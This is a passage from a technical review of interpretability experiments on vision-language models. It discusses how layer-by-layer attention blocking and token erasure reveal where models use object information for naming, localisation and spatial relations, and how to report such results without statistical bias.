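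Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, deal with floors by rescaling each score:

$$s'_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - s_{\text{none}}}{s_0 - s_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{none}}$ is the score with the image tokens removed from every layer, so a rescaled score of 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches the model without the image. Using $s_{\text{none}}$ as the zero point is better than subtracting the guessing rate, because a model can often do better than chance from the wording of the question. Palacios and colleagues still found values below 0 where partial removal did more harm than removing the image completely, and values above 1 where partial removal improved performance. The scale becomes unstable when $s_0$ and $s_{\text{none}}$ are close. If they are 46 and 44 per cent, an error of one percentage point in $s_\ell$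 moves the rescaled score by 0.5.

The order of averaging also matters for relative drops. Suppose the intact model answers two questions correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and the block changes these to 0.45 and 0.6. The relative changes are −50 and +100 per cent, which average to a gain of 25 per cent. If the probabilities are averaged first, the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.525, a loss of 12.5 per cent. A paper that reports a relative change in probability needs to state which calculation it used.

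### Two summaries of the curve

Suppose a researcher has measured the drop $D_\ell$ at each of $L$ layers, or for $L$ windows in turn. Two natural summaries are

$$\text{peak degradation} = \max_\ell D_\ell, \qquad \text{mean knockout} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_\ell.$$

"Peak degradation" and "mean knockout" are descriptive labels, not standard terms, so it is worth checking the formula when they appear elsewhere. Mean knockout is unrelated to mean ablation.

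Suppose two models have 32 layers each. In the first, blocking the box lowers the score by 32 points at one layer and has no effect at any other. In the second, it lowers the score by 1 point at every layer. The mean knockout is 1 point in both, but the peak degradation is 32 points in the first and 1 point in the second. The mean would suggest that the two models depend on the box equally, and would miss the single layer where the first is very vulnerable. The peak identifies that layer but would make the second model look almost independent of the box.

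Neither peak degradation nor mean knockout measures the drop from blocking all layers together. For the second model, that drop could be 1 point or 60, because single-layer drops don't have to add up to it when several layers can retrieve the same information. The all-layer drop is therefore worth measuring too.

Shi and colleagues block single layers, then windows of three, five or seven layers, then all layers. If blocking all layers does severe damage but every window does little, they conclude that the pathway is probably distributed over the network. If a narrow window causes a large drop, they treat those layers as a candidate bottleneck. On LIBERO-10, the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts. Its success fell to zero when the action tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, and to 4 per cent at the most vulnerable layer of the sweep, so nearly all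 of the damage came from one narrow part of the network. OpenVLA's success fell to zero at several layers under other blocks, such as one on the text. The two models would look alike if compared only by peak degradation, so the width of the damaged region is needed to tell them apart.

The rule needs care when blocking any single window does little damage. This could happen if each layer contributed a small part of the information, or if a few layers each carried a complete copy. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can block attention everywhere except in one window. A layer in that window should restore most of the performance by itself only if it carries a complete copy.

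Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way as averages over layers. Shi and colleagues stopped $\pi_{0.5}$'s action tokens from attending to two formatting tokens, the start-of-sequence marker and a newline. The average drop over the four task sets was 8.5 points, but LIBERO-10 lost 36 points while the other sets stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Why the highest value is too high

Blocking any set of tokens, even irrelevant ones, changes some answers by chance. Take 500 questions and suppose that a block at a certain layer flips 5 per cent of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true net effect is zero, but a particular sample of 500 will rarely show exactly zero. If a share $f$ of the $n$ answers flips and the net drop is $d$, the standard error of the drop is

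$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{500}} = 0.01,$$

or 1 percentage point. This formula relies on both runs using the same questions. Treating the runs as two separate samples would give a standard error of about 3.1 points for a model with 60 per cent accuracy, and could hide real effects.

Suppose a researcher measures 32 such layers, with no true effect at any of them and independent noise at each. The mean of the 32 values has a standard error of only $1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.18$ points, so it stays close to zero, but noise alone makes the largest value about 2.1 points on average. If the researcher tests each layer separately for a drop at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81 per cent. The bias in the largest value grows with depth, from about 2.0 points for 28 layers to 2.3 for 64, so a deeper model looks slightly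 more vulnerable even when no layer matters.

Small samples make this much worse. Suharitdamrong and colleagues had 200 to 400 questions per task from their main benchmark but typically only 25 to 64 from a second one, WorldSense, and they note that the WorldSense curves are noisier. With 50 questions and the same 5 per cent of answers flipping, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the largest drop across 32 independent layers would be about 6.5 points from noise alone. Some changes in their tables also amount to a single answer. When they discarded video tokens after a late layer, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on speech recognition, which is one question out of 201, and fell by 2.22 points on another task, which is one out of 45.

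In practice the results for different layers are correlated, because every layer is tested on the same questions, neighbouring layers perform related computations, and overlapping windows block many of the same connections. A question that flips at one layer therefore tends to flip at the next, which reduces the bias, although only a perfect correlation would remove it. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5, the expected peak in the example would fall from 2.1 to about 1.5 points.

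Noise affects the position of the peak as well as its height. Suppose two layers have true drops of 10 and 9 points, each measured with an independent standard error of 1 point. The layer with the smaller true drop will show the larger measured drop in about 24 per cent of experiments, so naming a single peak layer on such evidence overstates the precision of the result.

The most direct remedy is to choose the layer on one half of the questions and measure its drop on the other half. The second measurement has no selection bias because its noise did not affect the choice. The standard error is larger, 1.4 points for 250 questions in the example, but swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. Choosing the layer from attention maps before any knockout also avoids the bias, provided the maps indicate the right layer.

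A permutation test uses all the questions together. For each question, the researcher randomly decides whether to swap the intact and blocked results, and applies the same decision at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. The researcher then recomputes the curve and records its peak. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how high the peak gets when the block has no systematic effect, and the real peak should exceed 95 per cent of these values. With 32 independent layers and a standard error of 1 point, the threshold would be about 2.9 points.

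This test doesn't work if the experiment includes only questions that the intact model answered correctly. Suharitdamrong and colleagues restrict their knockouts in this way so that each one measures a degradation and not a coincidental change. But accuracy can then only stay the same or fall, because every answer starts out right. For a model that is right half the time, the example with no net effect would appear to show a loss of about 5 points, because the flips from wrong to right would drop out of the sample. The box curve's peak therefore has to exceed the peak, not the mean, of the curve for matched random tokens on the same questions.

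Confidence intervals are useful for both kinds of sample. To compute them, the researcher resamples the questions with replacement, recalculates the entire curve, and repeats this many times. If several questions share an image, the researcher should resample images instead. An interval around the maximum is also biased upward, so it's better to report an interval for each layer, along with the share of resamples in which that layer had the highest value.

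### One head out of 32

Searching over heads raises the same problem. Wang and Xu tested whether a particular head in InternVL3-8B suppresses the effect of their push when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. They zeroed the output of each of the 32 heads at layer 27 in turn and measured how many more answers the push switched, using a sample of 100. Only head 21 passed their threshold, with an increase of 0.063, or about six answers in a hundred. The other heads stayed within 0.02 of the baseline.

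The other 31 heads give a rough estimate of the noise. If their largest deviation is at most 0.02, their typical deviation is probably near 0.01, and head 21's is about six times as large. Choosing the best of 32 heads is unlikely to produce that gap. The comparison is imperfect because removing a head that does little also produces little noise, and because the researchers had also picked layer 27 as a candidate. When the prompt asked only for the answer letter, removing head 21 changed the result by just 0.007, which supports the idea that the head matters specifically under step-by-step prompts. Correcting for the selection would require removing the head again on questions not used in the sweep.

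A similar scan in LLaVA-OneVision-7B found no comparable head, and its best candidate reached only 0.013. Every sweep has a best candidate, so reporting the top head without the results for the others can mislead. Wang and Xu call their result a proof of concept.

### Window size, idle layers and depth

The peak depends on how many layers the researcher blocks together. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on one task, identifying who is speaking in a video. They blocked attention to whole groups of tokens, such as all the video or all the audio, rather than to boxes. Windows of one and three layers produced shallow, noisy drops because information easily got around such a narrow block. A window of 11 layers spread the drop over so much of the network that the curve no longer showed where performance recovered. Seven and nine layers both gave clear curves,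 and they chose seven because nine tended to blur the recovery.

The size was chosen by looking at the curves, which is reasonable for choosing a setting, but trying six sizes and keeping the one with the clearest dip makes it more likely that the dip is partly noise. The results on the other tasks are less exposed to this problem because those tasks weren't used to choose the size.

Model depth was another reason for choosing a seven-layer window. The main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, has 36 layers in its 3-billion-parameter version and 28 in its 7-billion version. A seven-layer window covers 19 per cent of the layers in the smaller version and 25 per cent in the larger one, where a nine-layer window would cover 32 per cent. Blocking attention in a greater share of layers could partly explain a higher peak in the larger version.

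Overlapping windows also inflate the mean. Suppose a seven-layer window moves one layer at a time through the same 32-layer model with one vulnerable layer. If that layer is in the middle, seven of the 32 windows include it, and the mean knockout rises from 1 point to 7. If it is the first layer and the windows stop at the edge of the network, only four windows include it, and the mean is 4. Windows that don't overlap, such as eight windows of four layers, count each layer once, but a boundary may separate two layers that must be blocked together to cause damage.

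The mean also shrinks when a model has more layers that don't use the box. If the block lowers the score by 4 points at each of eight layers out of 32 and has no effect at the rest, the mean is 1 point. With 32 more unaffected layers, the mean falls to 0.5, while the peak and the number of vulnerable layers stay the same. Gains can also cancel out losses, since a 10-point loss at one layer and a 10-point gain at another average to zero. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found such a gain in a task with several separate images and sounds, where stopping the last token from attending to the wrong option letters raised the probability of the right one.

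Comparing where peaks lie in models of different sizes requires relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. In Wang and Xu's experiments, the effect peaked at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at layer 32 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The relative depths are 57 and 50 per cent, even though one layer number is twice the other. Wang and Xu also used a generous criterion for agreement between two datasets, counting peaks as matching if they lay within eight layers of each other. In a 28-layer model, that tolerance can cover 17 layers, more than half the network.

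The height of a peak also depends on the input. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues halved the video's frame rate, the degradation from blocking the question from attending to the video fell from about 10 to 4.2 per cent on speech recognition, but it occurred in the same layers. Peak heights are therefore hard to compare between experiments that differ in resolution, frame rate or window size, even when the peak positions agree.

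### What to report

A reader can check a knockout result and compare it with others if the paper gives the following:

- the intact score, the score with the box blocked in every layer, and the score by guessing or without the image;
- the outcome measure, the output token or tokens it applies to, and the share of answers that the scoring code could not read;
- the number of questions and images, whether the sample includes questions the intact model got wrong, and how many answers flipped in each direction;
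- the formula for the drop and, for relative drops, whether averaging came before or after the division;
- the full curve with an interval at every layer, and the same curve for matched random tokens;
- the window size, the step between windows, what happens at the first and last layers, and results for at least one other window size;
- for a peak, its value on questions that did not serve to choose it, its layer number and relative depth, and how many layers, heads and window sizes the researcher tried;
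- for a mean, which layers or windows it covers and whether they overlap.

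## Experiments that erase the object before the language model reads it

A small performance drop in a layer-by-layer knockout may mean that the model gets the object's information at other layers, or that it hardly uses the object's tokens at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers use mean ablation, replacing each box token with an average image token before the language model's first layer. No layer can then use the erased vectors, so the drop in performance measures how much the model depends on them, though not where it uses them.

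Erasing an object also prevents image tokens outside its box from picking up information from the object's tokens inside the language model and passing it to the text. Most box knockouts still allow this. Suppose erasing an object lowers a model's score by 60 points, while stopping all the text from attending to it in every layer lowers the score by only 40. Other image tokens may then account for the remaining 20. Neither intervention removes the traces of the object that the vision encoder left in neighbouring patches.

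Using averages deeper in the network would not have the same effect. To save computation, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) replaced the attention and feed-forward outputs at image positions with stored averages in selected layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. Accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether objects are present, fell only from 84.8 to 83.1 per cent. The residual stream still carried each patch's own input vector, so the other layers could use it.

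One weakness of erasing an object is that it leaves a group of identical vectors in the object's shape. The model may be able to use them to locate the object even if it can't identify it, which matters most for questions about position.

### The first results on naming

Neo and colleagues ran this experiment on LLaVA-1.5 in 2024. Their images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and each contained a single small instance of the target object. They covered the object with noise and kept only the images where the model then failed to identify it, to exclude those where it could guess the object from its surroundings.

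Erasing the object's own tokens removed the object from a third of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also erasing the ring of tokens around it raised this to 72 per cent, while erasing 40 random tokens, slightly more than the object and its ring, produced a loss of 2 per cent. On hand-written questions such as "What is on the bed?", the losses were 33 per cent for the object alone and 87 per cent with the ring. The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 70 per cent, therefore depends on erasing the neighbouring tokens too.

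The figures for descriptions probably come from a small sample. Although 4,318 images passed the filter, the losses for object tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are all multiples of 1/39, such as 13/39 and 28/39. With 39 images, a loss of 33 per cent has a standard error of about 7.5 points. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between the object and random tokens, but it makes the exact percentages unreliable.

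As a harder control than random tokens, Neo and colleagues also erased the tokens that most influenced the model to answer "Yes" when asked whether the object was present. They identified these tokens with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output. Erasing the top 20 damaged descriptions as much as erasing the object's own tokens, which averaged 12.6, and erasing the top 40 reduced performance by 49 per cent. The object's region thus held much of the information, but the patches inside its outline did not hold all of it.

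### Naming and locating on COCO

Schaumlöffel and colleagues extended the design to bounding boxes and to InternVL-3.5. They started with 6,403 objects from COCO's validation images, each the only one of its category in its photograph. For each object, they used LaMa, an inpainting program, to make a copy of the photograph with the object replaced by plausible background. They kept an object only if all three models identified it in the original and all three failed to identify it in the inpainted copy. This left 2,248 objects (35 per cent) in 1,720 images. Inpainting is a better check than noise because the altered photograph looks natural, but the filter limits the results to objects the models could not identify from context alone.

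For localisation, the models had to give the object's bounding box, and the score is the success rate averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For naming, they had to list every object in the image that belongs to a COCO category, and an answer counted as correct if it included the target. Both scores in the table are percentages.

| Tokens erased | LLaVA-7B box | LLaVA-7B name | LLaVA-13B box | LLaVA-13B name | InternVL-8B box | InternVL-8B name |
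|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7 | 55.3 | 43.7 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object plus one ring | 0.7 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest-gradient tokens | 15.8 | 44.0 | 13.1 | 49.2 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
| Random tokens | 35.1 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

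The object covered 8 per cent of the tokens in LLaVA. In InternVL, it covered 13 per cent of the thumbnail and 10 per cent of the tiles. The last two rows use 8 per cent of all tokens for LLaVA and 16 per cent for InternVL.

Replacing random tokens with average vectors does little harm, so the large losses come from losing the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that localisation suffers more than naming, which is true in relative terms. Localisation fell by 83 to 84 per cent in all three models, and naming fell by 52 to 67 per cent. In absolute terms, LLaVA-7B lost more on naming (38.7 points) than on localisation (29.4 points), because its naming score was higher to begin with.

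About half of an object's tokens, scattered over its area, are nearly enough for InternVL to name it. Erasing a random 48 per cent of the image's tokens also erases about half of a typical object's tokens, yet the naming score fell only from 83.3 to 81.7 per cent. The localisation score fell further, from 72.6 to 59.0. Redundancy among an object's tokens may also explain why erasing its interior did so little damage, since the border tokens were still there. Erasing only the border would test whether the model needs it.

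The conclusion that the essential information for both tasks lies within the object's boundaries is better supported for naming than for localisation. Removing the gradient-chosen tokens harmed naming far less than removing the object tokens did. But in InternVL it lowered localisation by 56.4 points, close to the 61.4 lost without the object tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pascal VOC, another collection of annotated photographs, and the two effects were almost equal: InternVL's localisation fell from 85.8 per cent to 26.4 without the object tokens and to 27.0 without the gradient-chosen ones. Some of the gradient-chosen tokens must lie inside the object, so these results don't prove that the model relies on the background to localise objects.

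Even without the object's tokens, the models named it in 19 to 33 per cent of cases. They may have guessed from context. On inpainted photographs, they named the missing object in 27 to 45 per cent of cases when given the list prompt, and said it was present in 56 to 70 per cent when asked a yes/no question. The filter can't have used the same list prompt as the naming test, because every intact score would then be 100 per cent. The other likely explanation is that the encoder spread information about the object to neighbouring patches. Erasing a ring of surrounding tokens as well lowered the scores further, which fits this explanation, but a second ring only took LLaVA-7B from 11.3 to 10.6 per cent. Scoring the filtered inpainted photographs with the list prompt would separate the two explanations, because those images contain no trace of the object for the encoder to spread.

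InternVL also receives the image in two forms, a thumbnail and a set of tiles, and either is usually enough to name the object. Erasing the object only in the thumbnail lowered naming by 9.5 points, and erasing it only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Erasing it in both lowered naming by 50.1 points, far more than the 16.1 that the separate losses add up to. The model depends much more on the thumbnail for its box. Localisation fell by 36.4 points when the object was erased only in the thumbnail, and by 9.7 when it was erased only in the tiles. The tiles mattered most for small objects, and erasing large objects in the tiles slightly improved localisation.

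Experiments on video gave similar results for naming. Zhang and colleagues, in *CircuitProbe*, selected questions that a model answered correctly until they masked the critical object. In the video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, erasing an average of 354 object tokens left 17.3 per cent of open-ended answers correct, compared with 89.3 per cent after erasing 900 random tokens. When they filled all the erased positions with the word vector for the object's name, such as "towel", accuracy rose to 82.9 per cent. Most of these questions evidently required the object's identity and little information about its appearance.

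The random control gave a less clear result in LLaVA-OneVision, another model in the study. In its video-trained version, erasing 100 random tokens made 9.5 per cent of the answers wrong, and erasing 900 made 9.6 per cent wrong. Because this loss didn't grow with the number of tokens, it probably reflects unstable answers in a sample where every answer was initially correct. Erasing the object made 39.2 per cent of this model's answers wrong, so about a quarter of that loss may have nothing to do with the object.

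### Do object tokens form a container?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that a model finds an object's bounding box by "containerization", in which the object's tokens together mark out its extent and their arrangement inside that area hardly matters. On this account, the model would find the same box even if a dog's ear were where its tail should be.

They first tested this by enlarging objects, copying randomly chosen object tokens into the one or two rings around the object. The enlarged area then contained the right kind of content in the wrong places. The predicted boxes grew to match. This fits the container account, but any method that draws a box around everything dog-like would also draw a larger box.

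Shuffling the tokens inside the object's outline is a more direct test. It leaves the extent unchanged and destroys the arrangement.

| Localisation score | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The two LLaVA models behave as the container account predicts, but InternVL does not. The object shuffle lowered its score by 34.9 points, which is almost half its score and about half of the drop from shuffling all image tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the effect of the object shuffle as slight, which is wrong for InternVL, the most accurate of their three models.

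A weaker version of the claim may still hold for InternVL. A model whose boxes all passed the 0.5 threshold but failed at 0.7 and 0.9 would score 33.3 per cent, so a score of 37.7 is compatible with roughly correct boxes for nearly every object. The model could infer an object's approximate extent from which tokens are present and use their arrangement to place the edges. The LLaVA models may have lost little because their boxes were already imprecise. Separate scores for the three thresholds would show whether this explanation is right. InternVL's tokens also cover larger blocks of pixels, so moving one token displaces more of the object.

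Shuffling had little effect on naming, even across the whole image. LLaVA-7B's score rose from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent, and InternVL's fell from 83.3 to 81.2. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) had earlier described such models as insensitive to the order of image tokens, although scores fell on most benchmarks. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports only minor drops for LLaVA-1.5-7B on four question-answering benchmarks and calls this a "bag-of-tokens" tendency. That description does not fit localisation, which collapsed under shuffling. Shuffled tokens keep any position information that the encoder gave them, so a correct box also requires the tokens to be in the right places in the sequence.

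### Spatial relations with one object erased

If a model has to locate two objects before it can tell how they are related, erasing one of them should ruin its answers about both location and relation. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* with photographs from What's Up, a benchmark of pairs of household objects. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) introduced the benchmark, which has two subsets. In the first, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the second, it is in front of, behind, left of or right of another object on a tabletop.

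Liu and colleagues used 614 of these images and dropped the "on" and "under" cases. They erased either the target, whose position the question asks about, or the reference, the object the target is compared with. The localisation scores use the same three thresholds as before, and the relation question has four options. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent.

| Tokens erased | Share of tokens | Target box | Reference box | Relation |
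|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target without its outer ring | 2.2 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| Target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Random, as many as target | 4.2 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 95.4 |
| Target plus one ring | 6.7 | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Random, as many as target plus ring | 6.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 6.5 | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Random, as many as reference | 6.5 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 95.0 |
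| Reference plus one ring | 10.2 | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |

Erasing the target cut its localisation score from 84.53 to 19.60 per cent but lowered relation accuracy only from 96.11 to 94.79 per cent, a drop of about eight answers in 614. Erasing the reference harmed relation accuracy less than erasing the same number of random tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the approximate locations of objects but not their exact boundaries.

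The localisation score exaggerates the contrast. It averages three thresholds, so with a score of 19.6 per cent, up to 59 per cent of the boxes could have passed at 0.5. Many boxes could therefore be roughly right, and "left of" requires only a rough position. The row with one ring added is better evidence, because the model chose the right relation in 89.7 per cent of cases even though at most 8 per cent of the target boxes can have passed at 0.5. Even there, a box that fails at 0.5 may be on the correct side of the reference.

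In that row, relation accuracy was also 4.8 points lower than with equally many random tokens erased, compared with a gap of 0.6 points when only the target was erased. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the removal of surrounding context. The ring may also contain shadows, points of contact with the table, or traces of the object that the encoder spread outwards.

Since only one object was missing at a time, the model had other ways to work out the answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the What's Up images it used as having a central reference object with the other object next to it. If the reference is always near the middle, the target's place in the frame is enough to answer "left" or "right". When the target is erased, the hole could still mark its place. Inpainting the photographs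 before asking the same questions would remove the hole, and erasing both objects would show how much the remaining one contributes.

Cui and colleagues also found evidence that the background contains the layout. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on one side of a named square. At the language model's input, they replaced the vectors for the left and right squares with vectors from a second picture, chosen so that the position information changed but the colours did not. This did not reliably change the answer, but when they also replaced the vectors for the strips of background in line with the squares, the model switched to the square on the opposite side. They saw the same behaviour in their other test settings, including photographs from What's Up, and in four more models.

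The encoder had therefore spread information about the order of the objects far beyond the objects. Qwen2.5-VL comes from the same family, so erasing a target and one ring around it may well leave such information in place. This would explain why relation accuracy survives when localisation fails, even if the model does not reason from the object's own tokens. When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from both the squares and the background, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, because the language model could partly reconstruct the order.

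The LLaVA results add little to the argument because LLaVA-1.5-7B performed at chance even with nothing erased, answering 24.82 per cent of the four-way relation questions correctly. Its accuracy stayed between 24 and 25 per cent under every kind of erasure, but there was no above-chance accuracy for erasure to reduce. *GSR-BENCH* (2024) reports similarly low scores for this model on the full benchmark, 25.0 per cent on the first subset and 31.9 per cent on the second.

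For the filtered images, even 25 per cent is too low a baseline. With "on" and "under" removed, "left" is the correct answer for half of the first subset and about a quarter of the second, so a model that always answered "left" would score about 33 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 40.2 per cent before erasure, only seven points higher, and 39.4 per cent after Liu and colleagues erased the reference object. The evidence that relations survive erasure therefore comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

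## Experiments that block attention layer by layer

To find out which layers use an object's tokens, researchers leave the tokens intact and block attention to them in a few layers at a time. Many of the early experiments on VLMs blocked attention to the whole image and showed roughly in which layers information moves from the image to the text.

### Blocking the whole image

*What's in the Image?* tested InternVL2-76B, about ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 80 photographs from COCO with the prompt "describe the image". A separate language model compared the objects in each normal description with those in the one generated with attention blocked. The comparison was scored with F1, which falls when objects go missing or new ones appear. In practice, the score could reach only about 0.8, because the judging model did not always match objects consistently.

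When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 was still 0.4, so much of the information must have reached them through the prompt. When the prompt tokens could not attend to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though the generated tokens still had direct access to it. *What's in the Image?* concludes that the prompt tokens hold a compressed description of the picture. But direct access should have been enough to identify at least a few objects, so the score of zero suggests that the block also caused another problem. It may have changed the prompt's vectors so much that the model could no longer write a sensible answer.

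The researchers blocked attention from a chosen layer through the last one to find where in the model this transfer happens. Blocking from layer 40 or later hardly changed the descriptions, and F1 rose steeply as the starting layer moved from 20 to 40. InternVL2-76B has 80 layers, so most of the transfer happened between 25 and 50 per cent of its depth.

Zhang and colleagues found two stages in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They blocked attention in a window of nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, using six types of GQA question with about 920 examples each. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered this probability by about 60 per cent on average when the window was centred on layers 0 to 4. A smaller drop near layer 10 averaged about 21 per cent on four of the six question types. A window centred on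 layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so the smaller drop could originate anywhere between 15 and 38 per cent of the model's depth.

Stopping the last prompt token from attending to the question also lowered the probability, by up to about 30 per cent, mainly when attention was blocked in the middle layers. Stopping it from attending to the image made little difference on most question types. So for these short answers, visual information passes from the image to the question tokens, and from them to the last token.

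The depth at which a model needs the image also varies with the task. In July 2026, Osaka and colleagues reported tests of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, on two kinds of counting question. They stopped the question tokens from attending to the image from a chosen layer onward and had the model answer directly. With computer-generated scenes of six or seven coloured objects, accuracy fell if the block began before about layer 44 (69 per cent of the depth). With photographs from TallyQA, a counting benchmark, accuracy fell only if the block began before about layer 24 (38 per cent).

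Osaka and colleagues also asked the model to reason step by step in at most 120 words, and varied how many tokens it wrote before they blocked the answer's attention to the image. On the computer-generated scenes, a block that began after 32 tokens did about two thirds as much damage as one that began after the first token, and by 64 tokens the damage was small. On TallyQA, the damage had faded by 32 tokens. Blocking the answer's attention from layer 40 onward did about as much damage as blocking it in every layer, so access in the first 40 layers alone was not enough.

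Text could replace the image if it contained the right facts. A description that listed every object's colour removed the loss, but the same list without the colours did not. In another test, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image's stored keys and values with those of a different picture. This swap moved the model's answers towards the count for the other picture, but the effect was smaller once the model had written down the colours it needed.

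This matters for localisation because a bounding box is also a long answer, made up of numbers that do not appear in the prompt. The model may need the object's tokens until it has written the last coordinate. Blocking attention to those tokens in a group of layers for the whole answer combines the damage from every step into one score.

### Blocking only the object

Zhang and colleagues ran a box knockout on the same GQA questions. In the lowest layers, most of the drop came from blocking attention to patches outside the relevant objects, while near layer 10 most of it came from blocking attention to the object patches. They concluded that the model first adds general information about the scene to the question tokens, then details of the relevant objects.

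The evidence is stronger for the object stage than for the general impression. The other patches usually outnumber the object patches, so blocking them moves more attention, and the experiment has no control that blocks equal numbers of tokens. *What's in the Image?* shows that attention in the early layers of InternVL2-76B concentrates on a few positions with no obvious meaning. If LLaVA does the same, the early drop may come from losing those positions rather than an overview of the scene. Zhang and colleagues also found that the other patches contributed less to the early stage in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B version.

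Schaumlöffel and colleagues extended the method to bounding boxes. They used the filtered COCO photographs from their erasure experiment. They blocked attention to the object in consecutive groups of four layers and in all layers at once. In both LLaVA models, blocking the early to middle layers caused large losses, while blocking the late layers had little effect. In InternVL-3.5, blocking the middle to late layers caused the largest losses.

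The paper's figure caption and method text disagree about which tokens lost access to the object, and the meaning of these curves depends on which is correct. If the caption is right, text tokens could still attend to the object in every layer, so the curves show how image tokens exchange information. If the method text is right, the curves show how text tokens collect information about the object.

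The method text is very probably right. The supplement supports it, and so does the description of a later experiment, in which Schaumlöffel and colleagues changed values at the prompt tokens "as in" the blocking experiment. Anyone who wants to reproduce the curves should still check this in the released code.

In the supplement, Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeat the experiment with single layers and with groups of six. According to the caption, localisation fell sharply in the same regions as before, while naming remained largely stable across the network. Adding surrounding tokens to the block lowered localisation further. Blocking wider groups of layers did more damage, especially to naming, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the model accumulates information about the object over several layers. Redundancy between layers would have the same effect, because a wider block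 removes more of the layers that could supply the same information.

Liu and colleagues applied the four-layer design to their What's Up photographs and compared the results with those from blocking the same number of random tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, localisation fell most when they blocked layers 16–19, while accuracy on relation questions stayed fairly stable under most four-layer blocks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, localisation was most sensitive to blocking in layers 16–23, and blocking several early and middle groups of layers also reduced accuracy on relation questions.

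The stable relation scores in LLaVA-1.5-13B are weak evidence because the intact model does little better than guessing on these questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers nearly all of them correctly, so its results are more informative. They suggest that information for relation questions reaches the text over a wider range of layers, including some earlier ones, than information for exact boxes does.

Blocking attention to the object in all layers reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance on both tasks the most, and by more than blocking attention to random tokens did. This is surprising because erasing either object's tokens barely lowered relation accuracy, and erasing tokens should do at least as much harm as blocking attention to them.

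There are three likely explanations. The block may have covered both objects at once, which the description of the method leaves open. The hole left by erasing an object may still mark its place, whereas a block hides the positions themselves. The block also increases the attention weights on everything else, which may itself cause damage. Blocking and erasing the same single object would show whether the number of objects explains the difference.

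### How much of the difference between models remains

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28, and the language model of InternVL-3.5-8B has 36, so the table shows each range as relative depth, from the start of its first layer to the end of its last. Layers are counted from zero.

Liu and colleagues give the exact layers where they found the largest localisation losses. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe theirs in words, so for their study the table uses the layers where they found the most influential attention heads. They report that these layers are consistent with the blocking results.

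| Model | Measurement | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Largest localisation loss, What's Up | 16–19 | 40–50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Largest localisation loss, What's Up | 16–23 | 57–86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Most influential heads, COCO | 11–16 | 34–53% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Most influential heads, COCO | 16–22 | 44–64% |

Converting layer numbers to relative depth increases the difference between the two models that Liu and colleagues tested. Both ranges start at layer 16, which is much deeper in a 28-layer network than in a 40-layer one. The midpoints of the ranges are two layers apart but differ by 26 percentage points in relative depth. The ranges don't overlap in relative depth, but the gap between them is only seven points, less than the width of one four-layer group in either model.

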